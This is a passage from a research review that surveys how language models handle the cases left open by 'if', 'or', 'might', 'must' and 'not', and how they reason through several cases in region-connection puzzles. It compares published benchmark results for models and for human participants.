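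The conversational reading also does not explain some of the errors that Richardson and colleagues recorded. Reading "either asteroid B is visible or moon 2 is visible" as "one and not the other" gives no reason to choose moon 2. The reading could still explain the errors on problems like the one about the alchemist, and this is easy to test. Adding a sentence such as "cosmic dust and vital mercury may have any other properties as well" would cancel the implicature without changing the logic. If the fallacies then disappeared, most of them would not have been errors of reasoning.

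### Models since early 2025

No published study seems to have retested the erotetic problems on models from late 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence comes from classic tests of human bias. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the errors that earlier studies found on these tests. Many of GPT-3.5's wrong answers on such tests came from slips in calculation, or from correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer, rather than from human-like mistakes. But new models may have memorized the solutions to the classic tests, so generated problems like those of Richardson and colleagues would be more informative.

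*Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) had models simulate people with various profiles taking cognitive reflection tests, which are short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never gave a tempting wrong answer, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave one in 2,400 answers. Claude Sonnet 5 gave one 33.3% of the time on one of the tests, the same as people after an adjustment for familiarity with the puzzles. On another test, its rate was 25.5%, compared with 41.1% for people. About half of the people Claude Sonnet 5 simulated got everything right.

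Switching off the models' thinking removed most of these errors in Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Errors made in haste should have become more common without thinking, so this suggests that the models worked out what a person with that profile might get wrong and gave that answer on purpose. A retest of the erotetic problems on current models would therefore need to avoid asking them to answer as a person would.

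## How do models treat the cases left open by "if" and "might"?

A sentence with "if" describes one situation and leaves the listener to work out the others, unlike a sentence with "or", which names its alternatives. On the truth-table reading, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50" leaves three cases open: Paul mows and gets the money, he gets it without mowing (for cooking dinner, say), or he neither mows nor gets paid.

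Anyone who interprets the sentence as "only if he mows the lawn" rules out the case in which Paul gets the money without mowing. Children were also slowest to list the corresponding case in Barrouillet's experiments on white shirts and green trousers.

### When "if" sounds like "only if"

Dropping that case can reflect a sensible inference about the speaker. If Mary meant to pay Paul whatever he did, she had no reason to bring up the lawn, so listeners assume she has named every condition that matters. Linguists usually group this with the inference from "some" to "not all".

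The inference depends on what the sentence is about, though. "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven" doesn't suggest that there is no pizza if John isn't hungry. Linguists call such sentences biscuit conditionals. Listeners who understand them as intended rule out a different case, here the one in which John isn't hungry and there is no pizza.

| Reading of "if A then B" | A and B | B without A | Neither |
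|---|---|---|---|
| Truth table | open | open | open |
| "Only if" | open | ruled out | open |
| Biscuit | open | open | ruled out |

*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models, tested in October and November 2025, with 313 people in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In the critical items, the if-part was false. For example, Mary had said that Paul would get €50 if he mowed the lawn, but the lawn was still unmown. The question was whether, based on what Mary had said, Paul got the €50.

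On items like the one about the lawn, people gave the "only if" answer, that he did not, more than 88% of the time. On the biscuit items, they said 57% of the time that the pizza was there. Few models switched between these readings. Twelve of the 25 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the truth table for both kinds of sentence. Eight others, including Llama 3.3 70B, treated every "if" as "if and only if". Llama 3.3 gave the expected answer on 97% of the lawn items but only 17% of the biscuit items. Reasoning models scored no better than the other models.

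Morosi and colleagues conclude that models handle literal meaning well but often miss what people infer in conversation. The result looks more favourable on the question of missing cases, because a model that follows the truth table has kept all three cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected answer on 11% of the lawn-type items and 3% of the biscuit items. It probably usually replied that Mary's words don't settle the matter, because if it had always answered yes or no, it would usually have claimed that Paul got paid for nothing and that there was no pizza. Morosi and colleagues sorted people's answers into true, false and undetermined but models' answers only into true and false, so that reply had no category of its own.

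The answers from the eight "only if" models are harder to interpret. "No" may mean that Paul did not get the money, or that nothing Mary said shows that he did. So a model that says "no" to nearly everything may have dropped a case or kept them all. Asking whether a conclusion *follows* removes this ambiguity.

### Arguments that fail once "must" appears

Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024) began this line of research with *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They asked 29 models questions of the form "From these premises, can we infer this conclusion?" Each inference pattern had 20 ordinary examples and 20 with made-up words, such as "the flugel was blimmed". They also tested patterns with two premises by presenting the premises in reverse order.

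Four of the patterns were fallacies that would be valid if "if" meant "only if". One example is inferring that Mary was at the wedding from the premises "If Mary was at the wedding, then Sue was at the wedding" and "Sue was at the wedding". This overlooks the case in which Sue came without Mary. Other patterns were plainly valid, and some were simple inferences with "must" and "might".

Holliday and colleagues prompted the models in three ways. They asked for only "yes" or "no", gave a few worked examples first, or asked the model to reason step by step before answering. The table gives accuracy on the patterns whose validity nobody disputes, where guessing would score 50%.

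| Model | Yes or no only | After writing out its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 87.2% | 91.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 87.7% |
| GPT-4o | 79.7% | 88.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.0% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) | 57.3% | 74.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.2% | 70.3% |

Worked examples made no reliable difference. Writing out their reasoning helped the models a great deal, especially the weaker ones, but even in the best result, about one answer in twelve was wrong.

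The truth table for "if" allows the inference from "If the match is struck, it will light" to "If the match is soaked in water and struck, it will light." Most models rejected such inferences, as people do, so they did not simply follow the truth table. This is compatible with the results of Morosi and colleagues, whose critical items tested only whether a false if-part leaves the then-part open. The main alternative to the truth table, on which "if A then B" means that B holds in every relevant case where A does, also leaves the then-part open.

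Almost all the models made two errors with "must" and "might". The first was to infer from "the keys must be upstairs or downstairs" that either they must be upstairs or they must be downstairs. This doesn't follow, since either place is still possible, and accepting it treats an open question as settled. The second was to go from "A might be true and B might be true" to "A and B might both be true". If the keys might be upstairs and might be downstairs, they still can't be in both places. A reasoner might make this error after picturing "upstairs" and "downstairs" without noting in each case that the other is false. But one of Holliday and colleagues' items concerned an envelope that might be upstairs and might be under a bed. An envelope can easily be both, so a model that answered by plausibility would have said yes without merging two incompatible cases.

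Adding "must" can also spoil a familiar valid argument. If the dog is inside or in the garden, and it is not in the garden, then it is inside. Now suppose nobody knows where the dog is, and consider this version:

- Either the dog is inside or it must be in the garden.
- It is not the case that it must be in the garden.
- So the dog is inside.

Both premises seem acceptable. If the dog isn't inside, the garden is the only place left, and it is not true that the dog *must* be in the garden, because it might be inside. But the dog may in fact be in the garden, and then the conclusion is false. The second premise here means only that the dog could be inside, so it doesn't rule out any location, whereas the second premise of the ordinary argument rules out the garden.

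"Must" means that something holds in every case, and "might" means that it holds in at least one. For a reasoner who considers only one case, "must be in the garden", "is in the garden" and "might be in the garden" are equivalent. The single-case default therefore predicts that models will accept the argument, and many did.

It also predicts that they will accept the argument when the second premise is "the dog might not be in the garden", which means the same as "it is not the case that it must be". Many models rejected this version, even though they agreed that "might not" implies "not must". Their answers are inconsistent, because if "might not" implies "not must", and "not must" implies "the dog is inside", then "might not" also implies "the dog is inside".

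Holliday and colleagues suggest that the models overgeneralize from the ordinary argument. The version with "not must" has the visible form "A or B; not B; so A", and the version with "might not" doesn't. Of the four hypotheses about how models represent possibilities, the hypothesis that they match wording fits this result best. A reasoner who kept both cases open would have rejected both versions, and one who settled on a single case would have accepted both. Similar contradictions appeared in arguments with "if". Even when leading models were asked the three questions about "or" in one conversation, their answers often conflicted, and the order of the questions affected how often.

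People might be inconsistent here too. Holliday and colleagues relied on judgements reported by philosophers and linguists and did not test ordinary people. Some of those philosophers and linguists dispute whether the argument about the dog is invalid, but the models' three answers conflict either way.

In another of their examples, the neglected case is merely unlikely. Only the Lakers, the Warriors and the Celtics can win a basketball championship, with chances of, say, 60%, 35% and 5%. It is certain that if the Warriors don't win, then if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will. It is also likely that the Warriors won't win. It doesn't follow that if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics probably will, because without the Lakers, the Warriors have 35 of the remaining 40 percentage points. The mistaken inference treats the Warriors' probable defeat as a fact. The models that did best elsewhere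 all accepted the inference when they answered in one word. Writing out the reasoning helped considerably, but most of them still accepted it surprisingly often.

### "Probably" in models from 2026

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 14,320 questions about "probably", "might" and "must". This is the closest later test, but it covers different patterns, so it is not a rerun. They turned reasoning off where they could, so the results describe quick answers.

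Three of the patterns are invalid: inferring "probably" from "might", "certainly" from "probably", and "probably both" from "probably A" and "probably B". The third fails, for example, when two independent events each have a 60% chance, because the chance of both happening is only 36%. A model that settled on one case and treated that guess as fact would tend to accept all three. The table covers only questions without a negative, such as "Is it true that…?"

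| Model | Valid inferences accepted | Invalid inferences rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 98.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.1% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.7% | 3.0% |

Sonnet 4.6 accepted about a third of the invalid inferences. This could reflect the single-case default or a bias toward answering yes, which is extreme in Qwen3 0.6B. GPT-5.4-mini leaned toward no, rejecting a third of the valid inferences. Hasan and colleagues found a bias toward one answer or the other in most of the models. They measured each model's accuracy separately on questions whose answer is yes and questions whose answer is no, and used the lower of the two as its score. Only 9 of the 29 models beat chance.

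That score also counts negated questions such as "Does it not follow that…?", which can sound like requests for agreement. Without them, 10 models score above chance instead of 9, and the best models do much better. Gemma 4 31B scores 67.5% on the stricter measure that includes negated questions, but it was nearly perfect on the plain ones. At least one 2026 model can therefore tell "might", "probably" and "certainly" apart without writing out its reasoning.

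### The same cases in different words

"A or B" leaves open the same three cases as "If not A, then B": A alone, B alone, or both. *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (Wang and Shi, 2025) uses this equivalence to compare three valid arguments.

| Form | First premise | Second premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjunctive syllogism | Jane is watching a show or John is reading a book | Jane isn't watching | John is reading |
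| Modus ponens | If Jane isn't watching a show, John is reading a book | Jane isn't watching | John is reading |
| Modus tollens | If Jane isn't watching a show, John is reading a book | John isn't reading | Jane is watching |

In each argument, the second premise rules out two of the three cases. Wang and Shi generated 24,000 questions from these arguments and related fallacies, including versions about what may or must be so. They scored each of ten open models by the probability it assigned to the right answer, divided by its total probability for "yes" and "no". For OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, they counted right answers on a sample of 2,000 questions. They also collected 710 responses from people.

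| | Disjunctive syllogism | Modus ponens | Modus tollens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96% | 87% | 2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 61% | 77% | 52% |
| Phi-3-mini | 84% | 97% | 48% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| o1 | 90% | 100% | 78% |
| People | 69% | 90% | 63% |

Modus tollens was the hardest of the three for eight of the ten open models, for both commercial ones and for people.

If a reasoner turned every first premise into the same list of cases and answered from that list, it would do equally well on all three arguments. If it does better on some than on others, either "if" and "or" produce different lists or the answer doesn't come from a list. The theory of mental models holds that the lists differ, because the reasoner pictures one case for "if" but lists every case for "or". The one case is enough for modus ponens, but in modus tollens the second premise contradicts it, so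 the reasoner has to work out the others. The theory therefore predicts the order in the bottom row, with modus ponens easiest and modus tollens hardest. Wang and Shi found the same order in results averaged over the open models.

Models might produce that order because modus ponens is more common in their training text. Wang and Shi provide some evidence against a crude version of this explanation. Accuracy was only weakly correlated with how unpredictable the wording of a question was to the model (−0.09). Replacing the ordinary content with nonsense words roughly tripled the unpredictability, yet the differences between argument forms largely remained. But an argument's form can be familiar even when its words are not, so the experiment doesn't rule out that models are matching familiar forms.

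From "Jane is watching a show or John is reading a book" and "John is reading", it doesn't follow that Jane isn't watching, because both may be true. Rewriting the first premise with "if" gives two more fallacies, one in which the second premise is that John is reading and one in which it is that Jane is watching. All three overlook the case in which Jane is watching and John is reading. Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected one of the "if" versions 99% of the time, while people rejected it only 23% of the time. Gemini rejected the other "if" version 64% of the time and the "or" version 66% of the time. The wording must therefore affect whether Gemini and people take the overlooked case into account.

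The gap was not universal. The 2024 reasoning model o1 answered every plain question and every question with "may" correctly, so it already treated the equivalent wordings of plain statements alike. All its mistakes were on questions about what must be so, and some of those may not have been mistakes in reasoning. If o1 took "A must be so or B must be so" to mean that one or the other must be so, then learning that B is not certain would leave A uncertain too, as in the argument about the dog.

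### Impossible, or merely unlikely?

A model also has to distinguish impossible events from rare ones to keep the right cases open. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested this with pairs of sentences that differ in one word. They compared the probabilities that models assigned to the two sentences, rather than asking the models for a judgement. The models had been trained only to predict text.

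The sentence "The cure for the disease was discovered by the…" could end with "doctor", "guest", "medication" or "stamp". A guest is unlikely to discover a cure, and a medication or a stamp cannot discover one. The models generally assigned a higher probability to the sentence with "doctor" than to the one with "stamp". But when the possible word was unusual and unrelated to the topic, and the impossible word was related to it, as with "guest" and "medication", every model assigned the impossible sentence a higher probability at least half the time. This happened in both English and Mandarin.

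Michaelov and colleagues tested the Pythia family of models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), throughout training. None of them rose above chance on these pairs, and the larger ones tended to get worse as training went on.

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked in models' activations for the differences between four categories. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with yesterday inconceivable, because the sentence makes no sense in any world. To compare two categories, they took many pairs of matched sentences and recorded the activation at each sentence's final full stop. They subtracted one activation from the other in each pair and averaged the differences to get a direction in activation space. They could then classify a new pair by checking which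 sentence lay further along that direction.

In models with at least two billion parameters, these directions separated the categories as well as or much better than sentence probability did. They also did better on pairs designed to mislead, in which one word was related but made no sense and the other was unrelated but possible. Those pairs came from the same source as Michaelov and colleagues' English sentences.

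The directions also reflected degrees of possibility. Lepori and colleagues used them to predict what share of people would call an event possible. For staying awake for five hours, five days and five years, the predictions from Gemma 2 9B were 94%, 67% and 25%, and the actual shares were 100%, 53% and 5%. Predictions based on the model's sentence probabilities stayed at about 60% for all three.

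Both results can be true because the probability a model gives a sentence depends on the topic and on how common each word is, as well as on whether the event could happen. "Medication" fits a sentence about diseases and cures so well that it can receive a high probability even if the network also represents the fact that medications don't discover anything. Michaelov and colleagues found that word frequency and relatedness to the context each affected the outcome, as this explanation requires.

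The two groups also label the same kind of sentence differently. Michaelov and colleagues call a cure discovered by a medication impossible, while Lepori and colleagues call it inconceivable, the category that the models separated most easily from the rest. The distinction between improbable and impossible, such as between snow and fire, emerged last as Lepori and colleagues moved to larger models, later layers and later stages of training. They note that young children find this distinction difficult too. Success on the shared sentences therefore doesn't mean that the models distinguish improbable from impossible equally well.

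Researchers found these directions using labelled examples, but a network may contain information that it never uses. Lepori and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that models do use these directions, since shifting a model's activations along one could change the text it produced. Each direction still classifies only one event at a time, so a model could place chilling a drink with ice and chilling it with snow correctly on the scale without treating the two as alternatives.

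## Do models see every case that "not" leaves open?

Unlike a sentence with "or" or "if", a sentence with "not" may describe only the case that it rules out. For example, "It is not true that the door is locked and the alarm is on" leaves the listener to work out that three cases remain:

- The door is unlocked and the alarm is off.
- The door is unlocked and the alarm is on.
- The door is locked and the alarm is off.

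Someone who then learns that the door is unlocked can't conclude anything about the alarm. But a listener who pictured only the first case will wrongly infer that the alarm is off. The same listener would have no trouble with "The door is not locked and neither is the alarm on", because only the first case fits it. A reasoner who keeps too few cases should therefore do badly on "not both" and well on "neither", although the two sentences have the same parts.

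A language model can also fail in a simpler way, by answering as if "not" weren't there. Most research on negation in language models is about this failure.

### People tend to stop at "neither"

In *The negations of conjunctions, conditionals, and disjunctions* (2014), Khemlani, Orenes and Johnson-Laird tested people on both kinds of sentence. For example, they told 22 people that Bob denied that he wore a yellow shirt and he wore blue pants on Monday. The participants then had to select every possible combination of clothes. Another 21 people wrote their own denials, starting with "No", of sentences such as "Mary likes espresso and she enjoys biscotti".

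| Sentence denied | Cases left open | Selected the right cases | Wrote a correct denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | three | 18% | 0% |
| If A then B | one | 14% | 28% |
| A or B | one | 86% | 67% |

Only four of the 22 people selected all three cases when Bob denied the "and" sentence. Ten selected only the case in which Bob wore neither item, and four selected some other single case. When Bob asserted the sentences instead of denying them, people did better with "and" (86% correct) than with "or" (68%), according to *Negating compound sentences* (Khemlani, Orenes and Johnson-Laird, 2012), an earlier report of the same experiments.

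Khemlani and colleagues explain this by proposing that people build the cases one at a time. People first negate both parts, which gives "no yellow shirt and no blue pants". This contradicts what Bob denied, so they accept it as possible, and many stop there. Those who continue then negate one part at a time and find the other two cases. With a denied "or", the first case is the only one, so people who stop early miss nothing. Lance Rips's rival theory, in which people apply formal rules, predicts the opposite order of difficulty. Under his rules, it takes one step to turn "not both A and B" into "not A or not B", but three to work out what follows from the denial of "A or B".

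The result for "if" depends on which answers are scored as correct. Khemlani and colleagues counted only "A and not B" as a correct denial of "if A then B", but 59% of people selected the cases that fit "if A then not B". That answer is acceptable under Johnson-Laird's later theory.

The experiments were small, and each person in the first saw each kind of sentence only once. People may also have heard "Bob denied that he wore a yellow shirt and he wore blue pants" as two denials, in which case "neither" is the right answer. That ambiguity can't explain the results of the second experiment, where participants rejected both parts in 66% of their denials of "and" sentences. But those participants had no facts to go on, and some may have taken "deny" to mean "say the opposite".

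### When models repeat the answer they should avoid

Early language models often seemed unaffected by "not". Kassner and Schütze argued in 2020 that training on raw text doesn't teach models enough about negation. In 2023, Truong and colleagues found that GPT-3 and similar models were insensitive to negation, and that larger models were worse unless they had been trained to follow instructions.

The problem persists in 2026. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly and inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?" They then checked whether the model changed its answer and whether the new answer was still the right type, in this case a city.

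| Model | Changed its answer | New answer of the right type |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.3% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 52.9% | 96.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.0% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.9% | 87.2% |

Even Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the original answer about 40% of the time. Models repeated it more often when they had been more confident in it.

These figures probably overstate how often models overlook "not". People rarely ask what is *not* the capital of Spain, so a model trained to be helpful may treat "not" as a mistake and answer the question without it. The test also can't show whether a model represented every case that "not" leaves open, because "Paris" is a correct answer even if the model represented no other city.

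Statements about what people should do avoid the odd questions, but a model that ignores "not" can appear to endorse a prohibited action. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) asked models whether they agreed with statements such as "They should NOT rob the store." Open-source models disagreed 80% of the time, in effect endorsing the action. Without "not", they endorsed the action 29% of the time and rejected it about 71% of the time. A model that ignored "not" would answer both versions the same way, so it would also disagree with the negated version about 71% of the time. Ignoring "not" could therefore account for most of the 80%, and a general tendency to disagree could account for the rest. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) proposes a score that separates models that don't change their answer when "not" appears from models that agree with both versions.

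Hasan and colleagues found that models' accuracy also depended heavily on whether a negation was a prefix or the word "not", even when the meaning was identical. Both forms leave the same cases open, so this result favours the hypothesis that models match wording.

### What "not" changes inside a network

A model can respond to "not" and still give the wrong answer. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six open models 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a…" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a…". They compared the scores each model gave to two next words, one right for each prompt. The models scored the right word higher 92% to 97% of the time with the plain prompts, but only 45% to 58% of the time with the negated ones. Guessing would give 50%. Yet in at least 95% of the pairs, adding "not" shifted the scores,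 if only slightly, towards the word that was right for the negated prompt. The shift was often too small to change the answer.

Zhou and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B handle "not an amphibian" in two ways. One is to suppress amphibians, which leaves other animals with higher scores. The other is to construct a representation of the whole phrase that favours something else, such as mammals.

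First, attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, carry information about "not" to the position of "amphibian". By the fourth layer of Llama, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the activation at that position whether the prompt contained "not". Around layer 14, other heads carry the combined result to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. Zhou and colleagues translated the output of these heads into words. For "not gas", the output favoured "solid", for "not in Asia" it favoured "America", and for "not located near the ocean" it favoured "inland".

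The researchers found at least one favoured word related to the negated phrase for more than 80% of the prompts, and a suppressed word related to the thing being negated for more than 30%. They therefore concluded that construction matters more than suppression. The test was lenient, because another language model judged which words were related, and one match among the top ten words in any of nine layers was enough.

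Later heads, from around layer 17, then pull the answer back towards words that usually go with "amphibian", such as "frog". Disabling attention from the best-chosen layer onwards raised accuracy on the negated prompts to between 64% and 69%, so later attention had been partly cancelling useful processing of "not" from earlier layers.

Yoon and colleagues, working mainly with Gemma 3 12B, reached a similar conclusion about the failures. They found that "not" changes the activation at the end of the prompt in much the same direction whatever the question. Subtracting that direction restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. In later layers, the change causes some attention heads to retrieve less information about the original answer, others to strengthen the general category, such as cities, and certain neurons (individual units in the network) to promote particular members of that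 category.

All this still happens when the model wrongly repeats its answer, but more weakly. For example, adding "not" to the question reduced one head's attention to words such as "Spain" from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model succeeded, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it failed. Doubling the effect of "not" on the selected neurons made the model abandon the repeated answer in 41% of the failures, while removing the contribution of the selected heads did so in only 5%. Here too, promoting something else seems to have more effect than suppressing the original answer, though the two interventions were not matched in strength.

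The neurons tend to promote the same few candidates whatever the model has to exclude. If Paris is the favoured city, this works well when the model has to exclude the capital of Spain but badly when it has to exclude the capital of France. Models changed their answer much less often when the answer they had to reject was also their usual answer to negated questions.

Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model further on example answers, made this habit extreme. On the type of question used in training, Gemma changed its answer 97% of the time, up from 58% before training. But on average, a single answer made up about 92% of its responses in each category. When that stock answer was the one it had to avoid, the model changed its answer only 19% of the time, down from 34%. A high score for avoiding the original answer therefore doesn't show that a model has worked out what "not" leaves open.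 Another method, which requires a larger correction when the model is more confident in the original answer, raised the overall score almost as much without the same loss of variety.

The two studies differ in how closely the promoted words depend on what the model must exclude. "Inland" is a sensible replacement for "not near the ocean", whereas the neurons in Yoon and colleagues' study promote one city almost regardless of the question. This may be because "near the ocean" has a natural opposite and "Madrid" doesn't. *New article out in JML on eye-tracking and negation* (Khemlani, 2014) describes a similar distinction for people. Orenes, Beltrán and Santamaría used eye tracking to test their proposal that people turn "not red" into "green" when a figure can only be red or green, but can keep "not red" in mind when there are more colours.

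Replacing "not gas" with "solid" is only weak evidence of the single-case default. A liquid isn't a gas either, but the prompt requires a one-word answer, so the model has to favour some word. In another example, a feature active after "not in Asia" promoted "England", "USA" and "Paris" together, but this doesn't show that the network represents them as alternative places where something might be.

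### A test for "not both"

These experiments negate a single description, so they can't show whether a model finds all three cases left open by "not both". No published study seems to have tested language models on the task about Bob's clothes or on an equivalent test of negated "if" sentences.

The closest evidence comes from puzzles about people who always tell the truth or always lie. If a liar says "B and C are truth-tellers", the solver has to work out every way that could be false. *Liar, Liar, Logical Mire* (2024) lists failing to consider all of these possibilities as one type of error that models make. One solution printed in the paper contains a different mistake. The model writes that if A is truthful, B and C are either both liars or both truth-tellers, then lists the same two cases for when A is lying. It recognizes that A's statement would then be false, but it should have concluded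 that one of B and C is a liar and the other a truth-teller.

A chain of thought printed in *Not What You Meant* (2026) looks more like the single-case default. The model reasons about rules such as "x2 is true if x3 is not true" and finds a consistent scenario in which a certain statement can be true. It then writes that a second statement "can be true, which makes t6 true", treating a possibility as a fact. Some systems for interpreting such rules accept a conclusion that holds in one consistent scenario, so the final answer isn't necessarily wrong. A single example also doesn't show how common this step is.

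A test could give a model the sentence "It is not true that the door is locked and the alarm is on" and ask separately whether each of the four combinations of door locked or unlocked and alarm on or off is possible. The answers would show which combinations the model gets wrong.

| Situation | Keeps all three cases | Ignores "not" | Keeps only "neither" | Applies "not" to the door only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
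| Locked, alarm on | no | yes | no | no |
| Locked, alarm off | yes | no | no | no |
| Unlocked, alarm on | yes | no | no | yes |
| Unlocked, alarm off | yes | no | yes | no |

Each column is different, so a model's answers would show which failure had occurred. Asking the same questions about "neither" and about the plain sentence with "and" would identify models that answer yes to everything or no to everything. In conversation, "not both" can also suggest that one of the two is true. A model that draws this inference would reject the situation where neither is true as well as the one where both are, although people consider the "neither" situation possible more often than any other.

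A model might list the right cases and then fail to use them, so the test also needs questions that add a second premise. If the door is unlocked, the alarm may be on or off, and a model that answers that it must be off has left out a case. If the door is locked, the alarm must be off. A model that ignored "not" would answer that it is on. For a model that kept only "unlocked and off", the new premise would contradict its only case, much as it does for people in modus tollens.

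## Can models work through several cases and combine the results?

Case analysis means deriving what follows in each possibility and keeping only the conclusions that all the possibilities share. For example, if the keys are in the kitchen or in the car, and both are locked, anyone who wants the keys will have to unlock something. A reasoner can get the wrong result by skipping a case or by combining the cases incorrectly.

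### Cases on a map

Puzzles about regions on a map let researchers control how much case analysis a problem needs. Many use RCC-8 (Region Connection Calculus), a system of eight relations, exactly one of which holds between any two regions.

| Code | How region A relates to region B |
|---|---|
| DC | They are apart |
| EC | They touch but don't overlap |
| PO | They partly overlap |
| TPP | A is inside B and touches its edge |
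| NTPP | A is inside B, away from its edge |
| TPPI | B is inside A and touches its edge |
| NTPPI | B is inside A, away from its edge |
| EQ | They are the same region |

Suppose a nature reserve borders a farm (EC), and the farm partly overlaps a flood zone (PO). A composition table lists the possible relations between the first and third regions, given how each is related to the second. For EC followed by PO, it lists five. The reserve may be separate from the flood zone (DC), border it (EC), partly overlap it (PO), or lie inside it, either touching its boundary (TPP) or not (NTPP). The reserve can't contain the flood zone or coincide with it, because part of the zone lies in the farm, outside the reserve.

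A second path connects the reserve to the zone. A lake lies well inside the reserve and partly overlaps the flood zone. For NTPPI followed by PO, the table gives PO, TPPI and NTPPI. The reserve must share some ground with the zone, because part of the lake is in both, and the reserve can't lie inside the zone, because the rest of the lake is outside the zone. Only PO is on both lists, so the reserve and the flood zone partly overlap.

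Longer paths need one more operation. Suppose a village lies well inside the flood zone, so the zone's relation to the village is NTPPI. To relate the reserve to the village by way of the farm, a reasoner has to combine each of the five possible relations between the reserve and the zone with NTPPI, then pool the results. If the reserve and the zone are apart or only touch, the reserve and the village are apart. If they partly overlap, or if the reserve is inside the zone and touches its edge, five relations between the reserve and the village are possible. If the reserve is well inside the zone, all eight are possible. The pooled list therefore contains all eight, so this path gives no information about the reserve and the village. A reasoner who considered only the case where the reserve and the zone are apart would wrongly conclude that the village must be outside the reserve.

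The method composes relations along each path, takes the union of the results at every step, and then intersects the lists from different paths. The standard version, called the algebraic closure algorithm, keeps a list for every pair of regions and shortens the lists until nothing changes. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of regions, which is manageable for a computer. If the given facts contain "or", the problem becomes NP-complete, and no known method is fast on every large problem of that kind.

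### More paths, fewer correct answers

In *Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners*, Khalid, Nourollah and Schockaert (2025) gave language models problems of this type with up to ten steps per path. They wrote the regions and relations as code numbers and included the composition table in the prompt, so the models didn't need to know any geometry. Each problem had exactly one correct relation. They also used problems about time intervals, which can be related in thirteen ways, such as one starting exactly when another ends.

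The table shows the accuracy of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, on 50 problems per setting.

| Steps in each path | Paths | Regions | Time intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 90% | 78% |
| 9 | 2 | 48% | 44% |
| 9 | 3 | 30% | 30% |
| 8 | 3 | 56% | 34% |
| 8 | 4 | 44% | 36% |
| 5 | 2 | 68% | 56% |
| Random choice | | 12.5% | 7.7% |

With 50 problems, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points. The drop from one path to two is far too large to be due to chance, but the drop from two to three is less certain. Length also matters, since o3-mini did better on two-path problems with five steps than on those with nine.

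Models not trained to reason did little better than chance on all but the simplest problems. So did two small reasoning models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. The two small models scored 8% and 20% on nine-step problems about regions with one path.

Khalid and colleagues also counted how many times the solver must intersect two lists in each problem, which happens whenever paths meet. The accuracy of o3-mini fell roughly linearly as this number rose. The researchers conclude that reasoning models imitate the algebraic closure algorithm only shallowly.

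### The same score by another route

Khalid and colleagues then fine-tuned ordinary models on 57,600 short-path problems about regions. Accuracy improved a great deal, largely because the models had learned a shortcut. If every relation on a path is EQ except one, that one relation is the answer, and a solver can ignore the problem's other paths. Khalid and colleagues call such a path trivial.

The published figures for nine-step problems with two paths show that a total score can be misleading. The table gives the number of correct answers for each relation, calculated from those figures. The two models answered different samples of problems.

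| Correct relation | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| EQ | 10 of 10 | 3 of 6 |
| TPPI | 13 of 13 | 0 of 2 |
| NTPPI | 13 of 13 | 1 of 4 |
| DC | 4 of 13 | 9 of 10 |
| EC | 3 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| PO | 2 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| TPP | 1 of 11 | 4 of 9 |
| NTPP | 0 of 17 | 1 of 5 |
| All | 46% | 48% |

The totals are almost equal, but 36 of the fine-tuned model's 46 correct answers involve only three relations. It also answered TPPI or NTPPI about eleven times when neither was right, so its perfect record on those two relations comes partly from giving them as answers too often. The correct answers of o3-mini are spread over seven relations, which suggests it was applying the composition table, though with many errors.

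o3-mini's three mistakes on EQ are surprising. According to Khalid and colleagues, EQ can be the answer only if there is a trivial path, so a model that looked at every path would have found the trivial one at once. All the reasoning models did better on problems with a trivial path, but only when they found it.

### Too few cases, or a failed search?

The drop from 90% to 48% could mean that the model can track only one case, or that it fails to find all the paths. The one-path problems are also a poor baseline because they need no case analysis.

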